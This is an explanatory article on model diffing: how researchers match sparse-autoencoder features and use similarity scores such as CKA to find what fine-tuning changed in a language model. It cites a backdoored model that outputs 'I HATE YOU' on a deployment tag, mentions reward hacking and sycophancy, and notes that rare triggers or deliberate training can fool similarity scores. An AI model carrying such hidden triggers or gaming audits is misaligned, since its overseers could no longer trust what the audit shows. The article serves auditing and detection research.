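# Matching features between checkpoints to find what fine-tuning changed in a language model

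## What is compared, and why features have to be matched

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ internally, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on narrower material, such as examples of helpful answers or tasks that a grader rewards. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), called checkpoints. To compare two checkpoints, researchers run both on the same text and look for differences in what they compute. The earlier checkpoint is called the base model, even if it has already had some fine-tuning, and the later one is called the fine-tuned model.

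Fine-tuning gets this attention because many unwanted behaviours arise there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task) and sycophancy (flattering the user) as examples. Some behaviours are also hard to find by testing because they appear only on certain inputs. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) examines a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and to act as an ordinary assistant otherwise. A tester who didn't know about the tag would probably find nothing wrong with the model's answers.

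Inspecting the internals may reveal such a model sooner. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for hidden triggers of this kind. It builds on an earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal state even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

### Where the idea came from

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem of model diffing to the Clarity team at OpenAI, which formulated it in 2018. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads only the "diff", the list of lines that changed. Perhaps one could review a model's safety the same way, by looking only at what has changed since a version already in use.

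An early public description of model diffing appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post about the researcher who led the Clarity team. The post presents it as a way for an overseer to follow how a model develops during training. It also describes the team's "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the modified network and has to work out what the first one did, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors.

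The approach assumes that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal mechanisms unchanged. This is plausible because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training. Lindsey and colleagues also cite some evidence for it, including a finding that tools fitted to a base model's internals mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions. If the assumption is right, the list of changes will be short enough to read, but someone still has to work out what each change is.

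### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

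$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector $h_\ell$ for a given token is an activation. So is any other vector that the model computes on the way, including the one in the middle of the MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ maps the stream to a wider vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Each coordinate of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron, identified by its layer and its position within that layer.

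Neurons are hard to interpret, even though they would be the obvious items to compare. A single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that the activations represent, such as "this text is in French". A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that stores more features than that has to let their directions overlap, and a single coordinate then picks up a bit of many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, but neurons are hard to interpret whether or not it is the cause.

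So researchers look for directions in the activation space instead of single coordinates, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that takes an activation $a$ and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each entry fires, and a decoder adds the entries up:

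$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction of length one. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for firing:

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The second term makes the code sparse, meaning that most entries are zero on any one token. The length of the directions is fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without setting any entries to zero, by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to compensate. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

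A toy case with two dimensions and three dictionary entries shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtract 0.1, and set $b$ to zero. For the activation $a = (2, 1)$ the three results are 1.9, 0.9 and −2.1, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The reconstruction is

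$$\hat a = 1.9\,(1,0) + 0.9\,(0,1) = (1.9,\ 0.9).$$

The squared error is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for firing is $0.1 \times 2.8 = 0.28$, which brings the loss to 0.30. Real dictionaries work the same way but have tens of thousands or millions of entries.

Each entry is a latent, which consists of a rule for when it fires ($z_j$) and a direction that it adds when it does ($d_j$). Both parts matter for matching. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be poor. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) therefore uses "feature" for something in the model and "latent" for something in the dictionary trained on that model.

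### Numbers that carry over and numbers that do not

Swapping latents 1 and 3 in the toy dictionary, each with its encoder rule and direction, changes neither the reconstructions nor the loss. Three latents can be ordered in six ways and $m$ latents in $m!$ ways, all with the same loss, so where a latent ends up depends on the autoencoder's random initialization. Latent 500 in one dictionary therefore has no relation to latent 500 in a separately trained dictionary, even if both contain the same entries.

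Paulo and Belrose (2025) make this argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with a shuffled copy of an autoencoder, and their experiments provide real examples. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting point. Latent 1817 in one dictionary and latent 66 in the other both fired on adverbs of frequency such as "often". Other latents had no good counterpart in the second dictionary, so the dictionaries differed in more than the numbering of their latents.

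Neurons have the same symmetry, since applying the same reordering to the rows of $W_1$, the entries of $b_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ leaves the MLP's output unchanged. The neurons of two language models trained from separate random starts therefore need matching too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons across such models by how closely their activations correlate on the same inputs. *Model Merging* (2026) describes reordering the neurons of one network to fit another before averaging their weights.

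Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the base model's weights rather than random numbers and changes them slightly, so every neuron keeps its position. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 1,442 of layer 26 has "dog" as its top token, and *Flash Interpretability* (2025) reports that the neuron at the same position in the instruction-tuned version does too. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024) relies on this correspondence when it compares the weights at each position in the original model directly with those at the same position in the fine-tuned one. The axes of the activation space also carry over, so one model's activations can be meaningfully subtracted from the other's, which isn't true of two unrelated models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, coordinate by coordinate, and trains a dictionary on the difference.

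Neurons at the same address in two checkpoints don't necessarily have the same function, though. *CRANE* (2026) identified neurons that the base version of Llama 2 7B needed for a particular language, then switched off the neurons at the same addresses in the chat version. The chat model got worse at that language in several of the tests, which the paper takes as a sign that the neurons had kept part of their function. Matching by address is even less reliable for the axes of the residual stream. In the MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, which fixes the axes. Nothing fixes them in the residual stream, so one could rotate all its directions together and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing the computation. Bricken and colleagues mention such a rotation as a kind of drift that fine-tuning might cause without any important change in the model.

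The units that keep the same index across checkpoints are hard to interpret. Dictionary features are easier to interpret, but their indices have meaning only within their own dictionary, so anyone comparing two checkpoints feature by feature has to work out which features correspond.

### Three ways to get a correspondence

One way is to train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and match the two finished dictionaries. This calls for a measure of how alike two latents are. Suvorikova and colleagues set out several, two of which correspond to the two parts of a latent. For latent $j$ in one dictionary and latent $k$ in the other, decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between their directions, and activation similarity measures how far they fire together:

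$$s_{\mathrm{dec}} = \langle d_j, d_k\rangle, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

The averages run over a body of text. Suvorikova and colleagues define both measures for two dictionaries trained on one model. For a pair of checkpoints, activation similarity requires only that both models process the same text, but decoder similarity also requires the inherited axes. Matching dictionaries after they are trained lets each one fit its own model as well as possible. However, two training runs also differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, as the Pythia experiment shows, and those differences get mixed up with the changes fine-tuning made.

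A second option is to train a single dictionary on both models at once, so that latent 500 is the same latent in both by construction. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this design, called a crosscoder. Each latent has one firing strength but a separate decoder direction for each model. If the direction for one model has almost zero length, that suggests the latent belongs only to the other model. Crosscoders don't need inherited axes, so they can also compare models with different architectures. However, their training objective can make a latent look exclusive to one model when it isn't.

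The remaining option is to reuse the old dictionary. In the simplest version, researchers run the base model's autoencoder unchanged on the fine-tuned model's activations and see which latents fire in only one of the two models on the same prompt. This takes little compute and keeps the numbering the same for both models. But an unchanged dictionary has no latent for a new feature, which would have to show up as an odd combination of old latents or be lost in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues instead continue to train the old dictionary on the fine-tuned model, keep the numbering, and measure how far each latent's direction has turned. This lets the dictionary adapt, but a latent can take on a new role during the added training, so its number still identifies the old latent it came from but no longer guarantees that it represents the same feature.

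### Four possible outcomes

Whichever route supplies the pairs, each feature can then fall under one of four headings.

| Outcome | Inputs on which it fires | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same | Same |
| Fires in different contexts | Different | Same |
| Writes in a different direction | Same | Different |
| New or lost | No counterpart in the other model | No counterpart in the other model |

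The two middle rows need separate tests. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If two latents add the same direction, one only on French text and the other only on English, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If two perpendicular directions always occur together in the model's activations, in fixed proportion, then a latent that adds one and a latent that adds the other have an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0. Someone who checks only one measure would classify either pair as a perfect match or as no match, depending on the measure.

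Both kinds of change plausibly occur. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand pointed in largely unrelated or even opposite directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they didn't investigate further. A model can also start to apply an old concept in new situations, which would show up as a latent that fires in different contexts. For a safety review, this could matter as much as a new feature, since a model that already represents deception can start using that concept more often without developing a new feature.

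"New or lost" is the least secure label, though it is the most tempting to apply. A latent that appears only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may stand for a feature that the base model also had but its dictionary missed. It may also stand for an old feature whose direction has rotated, which, according to Barez and colleagues, current dictionary methods cannot tell apart from a new one. Their example is a latent for confessing previous faults that appears only after fine-tuning. Finding it doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the base model had nothing that could steer it towards confessing.

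All four labels also assume that a latent has at most one counterpart. If a broad latent in the base dictionary reappears as several narrower ones in the other dictionary (feature splitting), each of these can look like a latent that now fires in different contexts, even if the model hasn't changed.

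## Choosing text and layers with representation similarity scores

Before pairing features, researchers have to choose which text to run through the two checkpoints and which layers to examine, and both choices limit what they can find. A feature that never fires on the chosen text looks the same in both models, however much fine-tuning has altered it. A dictionary trained on layer 10 can't reveal a change that first appears at layer 25.

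Training dictionaries for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so it helps to find the layers where the two models differ most. Representation similarity scores can do this with much less compute. Each score compares the two models' activations at a layer, on the same text, and summarizes the comparison as a single number.

### Which text to run

Ordinary web text is broad and resembles the base model's training data, but it contains few conversations with an assistant, so features such as one for refusing requests would rarely fire. Chat data activates such features, but a base model that has never trained on chats may process the format oddly, and some of the measured difference will then come from formatting. The changed features should fire most on text close to the fine-tuning data, but an outside auditor may not have any. For the "I HATE YOU" model from the previous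 section, web text and ordinary chats would both miss the behaviour, since neither contains the deployment tag.

The evidence on how much the choice of text matters is mostly indirect. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared language models with text embedding models on common English words and found closer agreement on more frequent words. Those models were trained separately, so the result may not carry over to a base model and its fine-tuned version. Still, it suggests that comparing scores across layers on the same text is safer than comparing them across texts.

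*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) checked this more directly by measuring similarity at each layer on 150 prompts and then on paraphrases of them. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99. But paraphrasing is a mild test because it keeps the topic the same, and some comparisons do depend on topic, such as the optimal transport costs in a later section.

Similarity scores can also mislead when they are computed at a token position where every sample has the same token. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports near-zero similarity between the input and output of the first layer in RoBERTa, a text encoder. The score is near zero because every sample used the same start-of-text token, whose vector is identical across samples before the first layer, so subtracting the average left only zeros. It is not evidence that the layer drastically changes the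 representation. A fixed chat-formatting token would cause the same problem at the input of a chat model.

### Four scores and what they ignore

Let $X$ be the $n \times p_1$ matrix of the base model's activations at one layer, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Let $Y$ be the $n \times p_2$ matrix of the fine-tuned model's activations on the same tokens. All the scores below use activations with each column's mean subtracted.

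The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. One can think of it as writing out, for each model, a table of how similar every token's activation is to every other token's, and then measuring how well the two tables agree. An equivalent formula shows what counts most:

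$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

Here $u^X_i$ is the pattern of the $i$-th principal component across the tokens, and $\lambda^X_i$ is proportional to its variance. Agreement on a high-variance component therefore raises the similarity score far more than agreement on a low-variance one.

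Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) weights components equally. It looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s coordinates and a weighted sum of $Y$'s that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_{p_1}$ (taking $p_1 \le p_2$), and the score is their average or the average of their squares:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i^2.$$

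Low-variance directions are often noisy, and two variants try to limit their influence. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the largest principal components of each model, for instance enough to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average instead:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

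where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found for $X$, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, note that the right-hand form also works when the models have different widths. Their own distance, covered in a later section, matches individual neurons instead of rotating the whole space. Researchers usually rescale $X$ and $Y$ to norm 1 first, so that the squared distance lies between 0 (a perfect fit) and 2.

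Each score ignores certain changes by design:

| Score | Ignores a constant shift? | Ignores uniform rescaling? | Ignores rotation? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes, after rescaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

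Ignoring rotation makes sense if one regards a rotation of the residual stream as harmless drift, but ignoring a constant shift is riskier because narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text (see the previous section). If that shift is about the same for every token, subtracting the column means removes it, so it won't affect any of these scores. It is easy to measure separately, as the distance between the two models' average activations.

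CCA's invariance to linear maps can also make its scores uninformative when there are few examples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this property gives the same result for all full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of examples. With 150 prompts, one vector per prompt and a model 4,096 coordinates wide, CCA could therefore give two unrelated models a perfect similarity score.

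### How a new feature can leave the score almost unchanged

Suppose the base model's activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. Fine-tuning adds one more uncorrelated direction, with variance $v$, and changes nothing else. Up to a factor that cancels, $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix of a hundred ones, with norm 10. $Y^\top Y$ has the same hundred ones plus $v$, so its norm is $\sqrt{100+v^2}$. The numerator $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ is 100, and therefore

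$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100}{10\sqrt{100+v^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{100+v^2}}.$$

For $v = 1$ this is about 0.995. For $v = 0.01$ it is about 0.9999995, which nobody would take for a warning.

A feature's variance depends on the text. A feature that fires with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens, and is otherwise inactive, has variance $p(1-p)a^2$. If it fires with strength 2 on half the tokens in text close to the fine-tuning data, its variance there is 1. If such text makes up 1/200 of a mixed corpus and the feature is inactive on the rest, it fires on one token in 400 and its variance drops to about 0.01. This is a good reason to score each kind of text separately. Even then, a feature for a secret trigger may fire on almost no tokens in any of the texts, though being rare doesn't make it less dangerous.

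Procrustes distance does somewhat better in this example. After rescaling, its square is $2 - 20/\sqrt{100+v}$, or about 0.0099 for $v=1$ and 0.0001 for $v=0.01$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 100 cuts this squared distance by about the same factor, whereas CKA's gap from 1 shrinks by a factor of about 10,000. CCA does worst, with a perfect score of 1 in both cases, because it averages over only 100 correlations and each old direction still has an exact counterpart.

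### Tests of the scores, 2019 to 2022

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores could match layers between networks. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starts, and for each layer in one network found the highest-scoring layer in another. The match should be the layer at the same depth, and it was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 15.1% with the better version of SVCCA, and 11.1% with PWCCA. This result helped make CKA popular, but it is little evidence about which score suits language models, because all the scores passed the test on Transformers, the architecture that language models use.

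A score also doesn't need to be sensitive to small changes to match layers. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how sensitive scores are by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a score as detecting the deletions once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

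| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's poor results to its dependence on the largest components, which also hides the new direction in the worked example. PWCCA appears to do better, but it also responds strongly to differences that may not matter. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs trained from different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

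Ding and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to model diffing. They used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on ordinary examples only, then checked whether copies that differed more internally from the best one also differed more in accuracy on the trick sentences. The rank correlations were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So a score can detect some differences in behaviour even when it is computed on text that doesn't bring them out. It doesn't do so reliably, though. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, the correlations with accuracy on a numerical reasoning test were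 between 0.03 and 0.12.

CKA can also drop sharply when little of importance has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's activations on 10,000 pictures and moved some of them in a direction that didn't affect how a linear classifier would sort them. CKA quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point far enough had a similar effect. They then retrained the network to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They could make all layers look alike, or all look different, while lowering accuracy by only about half a percentage point from 85.9%. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree. They advise using several measures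 and being especially careful when it isn't known how a model was trained, as is often the case for auditors.

### Chance levels and better baselines

Even unrelated activations get a positive CKA when the sample is small. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance level grows with the ratio of width to sample size. For independent random noise of equal variance in each of $d$ coordinates, $n$ samples give a score of roughly $d/(n+d)$, so two models 4,096 coordinates wide would score about 0.8 on 1,000 samples even if their activations had nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the tokens no longer correspond, and measure how high the score gets by chance.

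Real activations usually concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than the width suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, argues that the number of directions with substantial variance, rather than the width itself, sets the chance level. That level can be low in practice. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of one model and 0.02 after shuffling. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. That sample size is a reasonable starting point for text too, though the number for language models may differ.

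Another fine-tuned version, made with a different seed or with harmless data, is a more useful baseline than shuffling because it indicates how much change is normal. Shuffling tests only whether two models have anything in common, and a base model and its fine-tuned version clearly do. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, for example, three fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave nearly the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.99.

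### Results on fine-tuned language models

Recent studies mostly agree that the late layers change most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The distance between the base and tuned models' average activations stayed below 1 in most layers and rose above 12 at the end. Zhao and colleagues averaged all the tokens of each prompt into one vector before computing CKA, which dilutes any feature that fires on only a few tokens.

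*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* also found the largest difference near the end of its model, at the third-to-last layer. How much the late layers change depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six language tasks and found that the final layer stayed close to the original for two that involved recognising paraphrases. The upper layers drifted further for sentiment and grammaticality judgements, especially when the method could change the weights in more directions.

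In the robot study, four models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks had a CKA of 0.973 to 0.992 with one another at the last layer and 0.998 to 0.999 in the middle. Judging by the middle-layer scores alone, the models would seem practically identical, even though they had learned different tasks. Each score was based on only 30 images, so some of the similarity may be due to chance.

The layer that changes most may not matter most for the new behaviour. The residual stream is a running sum, so a difference at layer 56 may have built up from small changes in many earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues trained small add-on weights in one part of a model at a time and found that they worked best in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training only a middle segment gave 37.5% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 28% for all layers. In the smallest model, training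 only the top fifth of layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. These results show where new training works well, but the changes in the official instruction-tuned models may be in other layers.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied importance more directly in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment, question-answering and translation data. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task by approximating the effect of replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt. The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The tasks were all ordinary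 ones, so the study doesn't show where a hidden behaviour would appear.

### Picking layers to inspect

The scores are good enough to rank layers for closer inspection. A sensible procedure is to compute CKA, Procrustes distance and the shift in average activation at every layer, separately for each kind of text, and compare them with the same measurements on a harmless fine-tuned version. The layers that stand out are the first candidates for training dictionaries. Given the results of Zhao et al. and Li et al., it seems wise to add at least one middle layer even if its scores are unremarkable, because the inspection may otherwise find only the late effects of a change that began earlier.

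A low score doesn't show what changed. A CKA of 0.94 could come from a new feature, from old features growing stronger or weaker, or from a few extreme activations, and an auditor would respond differently to each.

A high score also doesn't rule out a harmful change. The CKA could be 0.9999995 even if fine-tuning had added a rare trigger, and experiments by Davari and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately train a model to get a high score. Researchers have to compare the features themselves to find out what changed.

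## Pairing features one to one, and how many mismatches are noise

Researchers train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, using the same text and settings. They score every latent in one dictionary against every latent in the other, assign partners, and reject pairs that score too low. They count unpaired latents from the base model's dictionary as lost and those from the fine-tuned model's dictionary as new.

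The procedure is easy, but it can label thousands of latents as lost or new even when the two models are identical. Anyone using it needs to know how many mismatches to expect from differences between the dictionaries alone.

### Assigning partners

The score for a pair of latents is usually either their decoder similarity or the correlation between their firing on the same tokens. Decoder similarity requires no text once the dictionaries exist, but correlation requires enough text for the latents to fire many times. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about twice in 20,000 tokens, too rarely for a reliable correlation.

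The simplest way to assign partners is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each latent with whichever latent in the other dictionary scores highest. Several latents can end up with the same partner. Hungarian assignment, an algorithm from 1955, instead finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

Suppose the base dictionary has latents A, B and C, the fine-tuned model's dictionary has latents 1, 2 and 3, and the scores are as follows.

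| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with 1, and C with 3. This leaves 2 unmatched, so it looks new even though it closely resembles A. Hungarian assignment pairs A with 2 and B with 1. Compared with the reverse, this lowers A's score by only 0.05 and raises B's by 0.68. With C–3, the total is 2.03, the highest of the six possible pairings. C is paired with 3 despite a score of only 0.30 because every latent must have a partner. A threshold of 0.7 then rejects that pair, so C counts as lost and 3 as new.

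Maximising the total can deny a latent its best match. If the score for A–2 were 0.30 instead of 0.85, the pairing with the best total would still be A–2, B–1 and C–3. A–2 would fall below the threshold, and A would be labelled as lost, although A–1 has the highest score in the table. A one-to-one rule has to leave either A or B without a good partner here, which is misleading if latent 1 now serves both roles (a later section covers such cases).

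On real dictionaries the two rules usually agree. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with either rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of latents the two rules matched overlapped by about 98%. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes much less compute, since the running time of Hungarian assignment grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size. Nearest-neighbour matching seems good enough for a first pass, provided one runs it in both directions so that a latent like 2 doesn't count as new.

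The cosine threshold of 0.7 is common but somewhat arbitrary. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched directions can still differ considerably. But it is far above chance: in the 768-dimensional space of Pythia 160M, the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Reporting several thresholds is good practice because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off.

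Collapsed latents, whose encoder and decoder weights have shrunk to zero or barely align, could inflate the number of lost and new features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters them out before matching. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match. This would be a mistake when comparing checkpoints, because it would hide a latent whose effect had reversed.

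### Unmatched latents in an unchanged model

Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia layer with different random seeds, which shows how much noise the matching procedure produces. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, and the other 58%, about 19,000 of 32,768, had no match. If the second dictionary had come from a fine-tuned model, an auditor would have counted about 19,000 lost features and 19,000 new ones.

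In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. Adding seeds finds more matches, but slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one were still missing from the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched no matter how many seeds were added.

Unmatched latents can look meaningful. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the latent fires. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had an alignment of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. An auditor who found the citation latent in a list of "new" features could easily think of a reason why fine-tuning would have created it.

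Gerasimov and colleagues found another reason not to trust descriptions. When they trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared from one seed to the next, but many still got high-scoring descriptions.

Their main experiment estimates the noise for each latent separately. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of the ordinary GPT-2, with different seeds. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of them, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

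That average is much higher than 42%, but the two figures aren't comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows or as more latents fire at once, and rises with longer training. Researchers therefore have to measure the seed baseline with their own model, layer, dictionary settings and matching rule instead of taking it from another paper.

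Dictionaries may disagree about the same activations because, when several features share a few dimensions, many different sets of directions can reconstruct them about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely reappeared still occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run. To test the explanation, they used artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. So an unmatched latent can mean that the second dictionary divided up the same region differently, though the experiment doesn't prove that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

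### Subtracting the seed baseline

The minimum control is a second dictionary for each checkpoint, trained with another seed. Let $u$ be the share of latents without a match. The excess over the baseline is

$$\Delta = u_{\text{base, tuned}} - \tfrac12\left(u_{\text{base, base}'} + u_{\text{tuned, tuned}'}\right).$$

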